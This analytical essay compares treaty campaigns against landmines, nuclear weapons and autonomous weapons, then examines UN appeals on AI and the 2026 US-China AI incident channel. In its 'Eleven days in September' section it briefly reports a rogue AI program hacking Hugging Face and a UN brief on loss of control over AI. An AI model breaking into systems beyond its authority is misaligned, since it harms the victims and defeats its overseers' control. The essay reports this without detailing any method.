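In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty in Ottawa banning antipersonnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The campaigners behind the treaty preferred a strict ban without the great powers to a weak one with them, and they hoped the great powers would eventually follow it anyway. Later campaigns against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons borrowed much of this approach. The landmine ban seems to have reinforced American restraint for about twenty-five years, but it did not restrain Russia. The other two campaigns have affected what governments say and discuss, but no great power has given up a weapon because of them.

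### A forum where any state can say no

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or touches a wire, so the victim may be a soldier or a child. The mine can still explode decades after the war. In the early 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose surgeons were treating the injured, estimated that mines killed or maimed about 2,000 people a month. In October 1992 six organisations that had seen the damage in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East jointly demanded a complete ban (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 2025). Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated their campaign.

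The obvious place to ask for a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments attach protocols on particular weapons. It already had a weak protocol on mines, and in 1993 France asked for a conference to review it. But the CCW works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. A majority that wants a strong text must keep weakening it until the least willing government accepts.

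The review conference met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, failed to agree on mines, and finished its work in Geneva the following May. The new protocol still allowed every country to use antipersonnel mines, but required them to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Armies could use long-lasting mines only in fenced or marked areas, and mines laid elsewhere had to destroy themselves within weeks. Russia and China, which had large stocks of older mines, obtained the right to delay these changes for up to nine years.

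The same conference did ban one weapon outright, lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned against them before any army used them widely, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the Vienna meeting. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. The consensus rule can therefore produce a ban that includes the great powers if none of them wants the weapon very much.

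### How Canada got around the rule

Several governments that wanted a mine ban began to meet separately during the Geneva talks. Canada invited them to Ottawa in October 1996 to discuss what to do next, and about fifty came as full participants. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised nearly everyone by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty. He had told the campaigners and the head of the Red Cross beforehand, but most governments, including the American one, did not know.

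Axworthy's plan required governments to accept the idea of a total ban before they could take part fully, so opponents could not join simply to weaken the text. It also allowed a two-thirds majority to outvote the rest at the negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Everybody knew a vote was possible, so the delegates never needed to hold one.

Austria wrote the first draft, and Norway, South Africa, Belgium and other small and middle-sized countries did much of the diplomacy. Campaigners attended the negotiations in Oslo, advised delegates and told the press which governments were causing trouble. The Red Cross supplied the military credibility that the campaigners lacked. Its 1996 study of 26 conflicts, written by a retired British brigadier, found that mines had rarely decided a battle. In April of that year, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led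 the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, signed an open letter urging President Clinton to support a ban.

Clinton had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines in 1994, earlier than most leaders. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, chiefly to slow a North Korean invasion of South Korea. The administration first tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another body that works by consensus, but it made no progress there. The administration joined the Oslo talks only in the final round, and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of up to nine years, and permission to keep the small mines that protect American anti-tank mines from soldiers trying to clear them. The other governments refused. Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, saying that the safety of American troops was "a line that I simply cannot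 cross".

A consensus forum would have granted at least some of these requests, and the United States might then have joined. The campaigners preferred to go without the US signature, fearing that if one country got an exception, others would ask for their own. The treaty therefore allows no reservations. Members must stop using, making and trading antipersonnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The campaign and Williams won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

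The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members by December 2025, and 31 states remained outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. States outside the treaty are thought to hold up to 50 million, about half of them Russian, compared with an estimated 160 million in the late 1990s. Legal trade in these mines has almost stopped.

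It is harder to say how many lives the treaty has saved, because the early figures were guesses. American officials put the toll at about 26,000 people a year in the mid-1990s, whereas the campaign's researchers found fewer than 10,000 recorded casualties for 1999. Recorded casualties fell to about 3,500 in 2013, partly because members had cleared land and wars in Angola and elsewhere had ended, but they have since risen. Common Dreams reported in December 2025 that the researchers had recorded 165,724 casualties since 1999. That total includes people hurt by other explosives left behind after fighting.

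### American policy from Bush to Trump

The United States never joined, so its behaviour is a good test of whether a norm can restrain a great power that is not legally bound by it.

| President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Signs a law suspending exports for a year (1992) |
| Bill Clinton | Extends the export ban and declares it permanent; refuses to sign the treaty but aims to join by 2006 if the Pentagon finds alternatives. American production ends in 1997 |
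| George W. Bush | Drops the aim of joining; gives up long-lasting mines after 2010 but keeps self-destructing ones (2004) |
| Barack Obama | Promises not to produce or acquire mines, or to use them outside Korea (2014) |
| Donald Trump, first term | Lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere (2020) |
| Joe Biden | Restores Obama's limits (2022), then sends mines to Ukraine (2024) |
| Donald Trump, second term | The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancels Biden's limits and orders a new policy (December 2025) |

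American conduct was much steadier than this until 2024. The United States is not known to have used antipersonnel mines between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq during that time, and in 2003 it moved mines to the Gulf region but left them in storage.

The treaty cannot explain all of this restraint. The export suspension became law the month the international campaign began, five years before the treaty opened for signature. Campaigners deserve some credit for the law, but they earned it through ordinary domestic lobbying. One of the campaign's six founding groups, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, had worked with the law's sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy.

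American commanders also had military reasons to avoid mines. Mines mainly help defenders, so they are of little use to an army that expects to advance with control of the air. In the Gulf War, some commanders were reluctant to use them because mines would get in the way of their own fast-moving troops. The US military scattered about 118,000 landmines of all types in that war, and in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found no evidence that they had harmed the enemy.

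Even so, the Pentagon kept asking for the freedom to use mines, and presidents kept limiting it, partly because of the treaty. Canada and nearly all of America's European allies had joined, so their soldiers could not help lay mines in a joint operation. Obama's officials announced the production pledge at a meeting of the treaty's members in Mozambique, and three months later the administration said it would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. This suggests that the administration took the treaty into account when setting its own policy. Without the ban, American forces would probably still have used few mines after 1991, but presidents would have had less reason to make that restraint a rule.

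Biden set the rule aside in November 2024, when he agreed to supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines for use against Russian infantry advancing in small groups on foot. American officials answered humanitarian objections by pointing out that the mines run on batteries and stop working within two weeks at most. Ukraine, as a member of the treaty, had promised not to acquire any antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch (2025) recorded that mine survivors protested against the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia soon afterwards.

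### Russia and China

There is no sign that the ban changed how the Russian army fights. Russia has used antipersonnel mines in Chechnya and, on an enormous scale, in Ukraine since 2022. It has also developed new types, including one that uses a seismic sensor to detect footsteps. It suspended some exports in 1994, before the treaty, but only of mines that were hard to detect or did not self-destruct.

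China was a major exporter of mines until the mid-1990s. It once had perhaps 110 million, by an outside estimate, and its officials now speak of fewer than five million. China has sent observers to the treaty's meetings and has usually voted for the yearly General Assembly resolution supporting it, on which the United States and Russia abstain. But shortly before governments adopted the CCW's 1996 rules, China stopped exporting mines that broke them, and many of the mines it destroyed were old ones that did not meet those rules. The weak CCW rules, which the campaigners had walked away from, may therefore have reduced China's stocks as much as the stronger treaty did. China also had no large land war to fight in this period, so it gave up little by showing restraint, which makes that restraint hard to interpret.

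### The first withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave the required six months' notice in 2025 and had left the treaty by February 2026. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) describes these withdrawals as the first in the treaty's history. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and the treaty now has 162 member countries.

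The campaign persuaded even Finland, which had relied on mines to defend its 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, to give them up. Finland joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. It decided to leave when Russia invaded Ukraine and mined much of the country. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) described Ukraine's announcement of June 2025 as a withdrawal, but Ukraine told the UN the next month that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Mine Action Review (2025), which monitors mine clearance, called the attempt unlawful. The campaign's researchers have found that Ukraine is using antipersonnel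 mines.

The 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, published on 24 November, counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most in five years. About 84% were civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria, where refugees were returning to mined land, had 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The report also found new mine use by the forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in a dozen other countries. Treaty members and charities destroyed some 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

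The withdrawals weaken the claim, often made by supporters of such bans, that a norm grows stronger with age. For 26 years most European members gave up very little by obeying the ban, so their obedience was weak evidence of what they would do under threat. But five departures out of 166 members is not a collapse, and most members still have enemies of some kind.

### A ban on weapons whose owners stayed away

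Nuclear weapons are a far harder target. Around 2010 several governments, the Red Cross and a new coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), began to discuss them the way campaigners had discussed mines, as weapons that injure people rather than keep the peace. Three conferences in 2013 and 2014 examined what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, harvests and hospitals. NTI's *Risky Business* describes the effort as a decade-long campaign led by civil society groups and countries without nuclear weapons.

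This time the campaigners used the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Only the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly every country under American nuclear protection had stayed away from the final negotiations. The treaty forbids members to make, possess, test, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

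The ban's supporters did not expect Washington or Moscow to sign, but they hoped to stigmatize nuclear weapons so that owning them would become embarrassing and expensive. ICAN's *TPNW First Meeting of States Parties* quotes a declaration from the members' first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, in which they said they aimed at "further stigmatizing and de-legitimizing nuclear weapons". The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, thought the supporters' strategy was to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons first among non-nuclear states and America's allies. If an ally's voters turned against the weapons, its government might refuse to host American bombs or help plan for their use. Banks might also stop lending to the companies that build missiles. Any of these changes would put pressure on a nuclear-armed government without needing its consent.

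The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join the ban treaty. They argued that it was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. They also said that it offered no solution to North Korea's weapons, lacked adequate means of verification, and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia opposed the ban too. China abstained in the vote to open negotiations and did not attend them.

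American officials took the stigma seriously as a threat to their alliances. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent NATO members a paper urging them to vote against negotiations and warning that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and visits by American ships. In 2020, when the treaty was close to taking effect, the Trump administration wrote to countries that had ratified it, asking them to withdraw. Governments do not usually lobby this hard against something they consider meaningless. But American officials were defending their policy, and so far they have succeeded.

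### Has the stigma worked?

Public opinion already favoured a ban. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons surveyed 1,219 Americans and found that most supported the treaty, but that support weakened when people heard the government's objections. Many Americans had likewise favoured the nuclear freeze without having heard of the campaign for it. In a 2015 experiment, however, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war to Americans and asked about dropping an atomic bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians, to avoid an invasion with heavy American casualties. Nearly six in ten approved. The experiment predates the treaty and so does not measure its effect, but it suggests that a stigma against nuclear weapons would have to change many people's minds.

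Some investors have moved away from companies that make nuclear weapons. The large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in them, citing the new treaty as one sign of changing attitudes. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted well over 300 institutions investing in such companies in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. Those 260 still had about $500 billion invested, and the companies have had no visible trouble raising money, since governments guarantee them decades of orders. Many of the companies also make conventional weapons and aircraft, so investors may have other reasons to buy or sell.

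America's allies have moved away from the ban. Germany and Norway attended the 2022 meeting as observers, a small success for the campaigners. But Germany's delegate said there that joining the treaty would "collide" with belonging to NATO, including nuclear deterrence, according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. Neither country came to the 2025 meeting. Japan also stayed away, despite pressure at home after its atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats made the campaigners' warnings more believable, but also made American protection more valuable.

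The campaigners' best claim is to have influenced what the great powers say. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, Russia and China, declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". ICAN pointed out that the wording resembled what the treaty's members had agreed in Vienna five months earlier. But India and China had their own reasons to warn Russia, and the phrase doesn't commit any state to anything.

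The nuclear-armed states have meanwhile moved away from disarmament. China had roughly 270 warheads when governments adopted the treaty and about 600 by 2025. The last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. The ban can't fairly be blamed for any of this, and a treaty that relies on a slow change in attitudes may need longer than nine years. But so far nobody can identify a warhead, deployment or doctrine that it has changed.

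### The first review conference

Members held the treaty's first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. According to Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 101 countries had signed or joined by then, and more countries took part than in any earlier meeting. Melissa Parke heads ICAN, so "exciting" is not a neutral judgment. None of the nuclear-armed states had joined.

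The conference adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and called on every other state to join. It also took nine decisions. The most practical was to set up a way to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, though members put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

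Some supporters would rather judge the treaty by this work than by its effect on the great powers. The British research group BASIC argued in *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) that helping victims and cleaning up test sites would be a key test of progress. Members can do this without anyone's permission, and people in Kazakhstan and the Pacific islands would benefit. But it is a much smaller goal than abolition, and members have not yet achieved it either, as they still lack a fund.

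### The campaign against killer robots

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In April 2013 a coalition that included Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban before such weapons became common. The protocol banning blinding laser weapons was an encouraging precedent. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

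The campaigners understood the consensus rule well, since several of them had been in Geneva in 1996. They accepted the forum because the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons belonged to it, and a ban on a technology that hardly existed might have meant little without those countries. Governments held informal talks for three years and then set up a group of experts, which in 2019 produced eleven non-binding principles. One of them is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

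The United States already had a policy by then. A Pentagon directive of 21 November 2012 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It makes senior officials review certain kinds of autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, but it does not prohibit such weapons. Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban two days before the directive, too late to influence a document that officials had been drafting for more than a year. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only machines that nobody could stop and that learned on their own, so few real weapons would qualify.

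UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the campaign from early on and called such weapons "morally repugnant". In July 2023 he asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and that October he and the president of the Red Cross repeated the appeal. The proposed treaty would prohibit weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. In December the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern and asking Guterres for a report. Of the three powers that mattered most, the United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025, under a new administration, the United States voted against a similar resolution.

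### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's next review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to meet the deadline. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

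The successive drafts described in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, show how the consensus rule weakened their proposal. Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence of events does not depend on that view. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed it early in the week. By Thursday evening its important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been offered as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

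That night the majority gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The Russian delegation had reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. That put Russia in a very strong position, because every state had to agree and only the others could make concessions.

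Under the final decision, a group of experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, which may or may not be legally binding. The United States had wanted voluntary norms instead of a treaty, according to Jurist, and that outcome is still possible. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and in the last hours the United States could leave it to Russia to object.

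People disagreed at once about the outcome. The Swiss diplomat who presided called it a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, says that the CCW has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, since the CCW added a protocol on clearing leftover explosives in 2003. But it has not restricted a weapon since the mine rules of 1996.

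The step forward is small. Since 2023 the experts had been instructed to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to elaborate the instrument itself, still without prejudging its nature. On the scale that runs from words to talks, commitments and conduct, thirteen years of campaigning have brought the United States and Russia as far as talks, and either country can still prevent those talks from producing a commitment. Guterres's request for a treaty by 2026 has failed.

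### Did the landmine model fit?

Two pairs of scholars had warned that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons might not change the great powers. In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017), Michael Horowitz, who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, and Julia Macdonald compared the campaign with earlier ones. Landmine campaigners could show the public thousands of people who had lost their legs, and mines were easy to recognise and, for a modern army, fairly easy to replace. Autonomous weapons had no known victims, governments could not agree on how to define them, and armed forces thought the technology might be very useful in many kinds of war.

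Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer supported restrictions but criticised the campaign's strategy in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They argued that the campaign had copied methods designed to ban a particular object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. They also thought it had relied too much on the argument that machines would fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, a problem that better software might solve. They preferred to argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity, and to ask for a rule requiring human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

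Events mostly support Horowitz and Macdonald. The war in Ukraine has made drones central to fighting, and both sides use software to guide some of them when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Autonomy has become more useful to militaries much faster than it has produced victims whom campaigners can point to. Mine survivors know what injured them, but people hit by a drone usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and neither can an investigator who finds the wreckage.

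The record gives less support to the idea that a better argument would have been enough. Over the past several years the Red Cross, the campaign and most of the governments on their side have moved close to what Rosert and Sauer recommended, calling for prohibitions on some uses, limits on others and "meaningful human control" in general. This probably helped them win over more states, but it made no difference to Russia, which in November rejected the word "negotiate" before anyone had settled what the negotiations would be about.

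Campaigners and small states have not yet tried leaving the forum, as they did to ban landmines. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about the subject will now have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, and the General Assembly could open negotiations by vote, as it did on nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined. The United States came close to obeying the mine ban because it hardly needed mines and because almost all its allies had signed. Autonomous weapons look harder to give up, more like nuclear weapons, since the great powers believe they may decide a future war. Allies could still influence the United States if enough NATO members joined to make joint operations awkward, but several of the most likely candidates border Russia and have just taken back the right to use mines.

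## What have UN officials asked of the great powers on AI, and what did they get?

António Guterres first warned the General Assembly about artificial intelligence in 2017, his first year as UN Secretary-General. By December 2026, his last month in office, the UN had a scientific panel on AI and a regular conference, but no power over the governments and companies that build it. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Guterres had called for something very similar ten days earlier, but the two governments were already planning to talk about AI risks when he spoke.

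### From an agency to a panel

Three national leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2017, and 135 did in September 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres was early to raise the issue, but he probably deserves little credit for the increase. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, did far more to make politicians notice AI.

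Britain chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Guterres said he welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern the technology, and named the IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants, as one possible model. A similar body might have had some power over AI laboratories. That year the UN created a 39-member advisory body that included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*).

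The advisers' final report, in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, but did not recommend an agency for the time being. The General Assembly promised the panel and the meeting that month in a declaration called the Global Digital Compact. Washington and Beijing were fairly friendly to this work, and were happy to discuss AI at the UN when they could write the text. The Assembly had adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on helping developing countries in July, both without a vote.

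### Forty experts without inspectors

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, again without a vote. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the difficult negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Rich countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Nearly everyone also wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it, although four of its forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Governments also limited UN staff to administrative help, partly because UN agencies compete with one another for AI work.

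The panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter briefs in between. It is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and it does not cover military AI. It cannot inspect a laboratory or make a company hand over data.

The Secretary-General proposes the AI panel's members, and the General Assembly appoints them. When Guterres submitted his forty names in February 2026, the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate said the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so it could not stop the panel. Two of the forty members are American.

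Unlike the climate panel (IPCC), the AI panel does not need governments to approve its findings, so it can work much faster. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports. But governments can more easily dismiss a text they never approved. Oweke also points out that the short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), the panel warned that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, either by acting on their own or through human misuse, and that the technology was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

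Five days later, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres asked countries to agree on how to test AI systems, measure their risks and decide who is responsible for harm. He also asked for companies to test any system children can use for risks to children, and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The Dialogue does not negotiate binding rules, so no government had to answer these requests.

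Guterres later said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Taking part was a gain for those countries, but it put little pressure on the two countries that lead in AI. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

### Eleven days in September

In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI program hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. In the second week of September a researcher at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, resigned, partly because people building AI believed it "could kill us all" before the decade was out. The heads of several large AI companies also called for slower development. On 14 September President Trump played down their concerns and said the United States already had guardrails in place.

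Guterres contradicted him two days later. Speaking to reporters before the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality. According to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), he said of the companies' idea of slowing down that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries took part. He wanted the leading AI countries to set up "mechanisms of contact, of exchange of information and some common guardrails".

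On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chinese officials confirmed that they had discussed AI but did not say whether they accepted the idea.

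The next day, the UN panel published a brief on the loss of human control over AI. The panel had produced it in about two months and used the Hugging Face hack as evidence. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the brief warned of a slight but real possibility of catastrophic and irreversible harm. In his farewell speech to the assembled leaders on 22 September, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and additional safeguards.

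Less than an hour later, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. The panel's founders had hoped that shared evidence would give governments a common starting point, but Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as he had already dismissed climate science.

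Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one speaker had treated the subject as a science-fiction film and the other as a non-issue. He said the useful question was which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, had called a Council meeting on AI for 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video.

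Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports requests from Bengio, Altman and Amodei. Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system. Altman asked for common standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to notify one another of incidents that mattered to global security and to have a way to verify one another's promises.

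Delangue, whose company had been the victim, was more worried about a few firms and countries controlling the technology. He wanted companies to share full records of what their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had done, and he warned against science-fiction imagery. He also asked for common standards for disclosing incidents, so all four speakers supported some form of incident reporting.

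The companies' own conduct weakened their appeal. Altman and Amodei both told the Council they would slow down if they saw a threat. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week or so since calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi finished their talks in Washington that week. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue, to meet by November, on the technology's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both the next day (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

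### What Washington, Beijing and London wanted

The Trump administration had objected to UN rules before. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later he told it that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Trump's main reason is economic and strategic. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and did not want to stifle it. He also thought that China would benefit if people came to doubt the technology. His position was consistent with the deal he made directly with Xi, since two governments can agree on a channel without giving any UN body a say in what American companies build.

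China speaks much more warmly about the UN. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of governments' statements to the Council, reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards. China has practical reasons for stressing development. American export controls limit the chips its companies can buy, and many developing countries share its complaint that rich states keep technology to themselves. So far, supporting the UN has required little of China, because no UN rule limits what a Chinese laboratory can do.

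Britain, which has no AI companies to match the leading American and Chinese ones, wants common rules. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "a single set of global principles and standards" that would reduce the risks while letting countries benefit from AI. He plans to make "AI for good" the main theme when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The foreign secretary told the Council that AI would bring benefits only if it was regulated, and that AI companies had to be transparent. Britain was less keen in February 2025, when, under a previous prime minister, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

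Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should set its own controls, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia block any result, as it did in November in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Did the appeal produce the channel?

Several of the UN's efforts came too late to have prompted the American proposal. Bessent presented it on 20 September, a day before the panel's brief, two days before Guterres's farewell speech and three days before the Security Council met.

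On 16 September, Guterres asked for the leading AI powers to be in contact and exchange information, which is close to what Bessent proposed four days later. But Slodkowski, who covered the remarks for Reuters, noted that the agency had already reported plans for the two countries to discuss AI risks in mid-September. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

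The two governments had also talked about AI before, without needing a Secretary-General to suggest it. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent gave other reasons for the proposal. He said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In November he added that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump had directed it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These statements are weak evidence against UN influence, because a member of Trump's cabinet was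 very unlikely to credit the UN after the president had denounced its "globalist scheme". The earlier planning is much better evidence, since it does not depend on what Bessent chose to say.

The Hugging Face hack is more likely to have influenced the talks. It happened in July, early enough to affect the planning, and it involved both subjects the Americans reportedly meant to raise, cyberattacks and agents. If an AI agent in one country breaks into computers in the other, the victim may well take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But no official has publicly said the hack led to the proposal, and Washington had other reasons to worry about cyberattacks. Bessent later complained of "dangerous" Chinese models people were using to carry them out.

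The industry's warnings in September probably mattered less. They came only a week or two before the Manhattan talks, and Trump at first played them down. But they alarmed the public, and that alarm may have made a modest safety agreement with China more attractive to him.

The UN might also have influenced China's answer. Beijing accepted the proposal between 21 and 26 September, and in those same days all four speakers at the Security Council asked for incident reporting. But China had long called for cooperation on AI and had little reason to refuse. It also got other things from the summit, including a two-month extension of the trade truce and an agreement to improve communication between the two armed forces. The channel would probably have come about that week without the Council meeting, because the leaders had already planned to meet and their officials had prepared something for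 them to announce.

In 1962 Kennedy needed U Thant because Khrushchev could accept a proposal from the UN more easily than one from Washington. In 2026 the two governments were negotiating directly, and Trump would have gained nothing at home by presenting the idea as the UN's.

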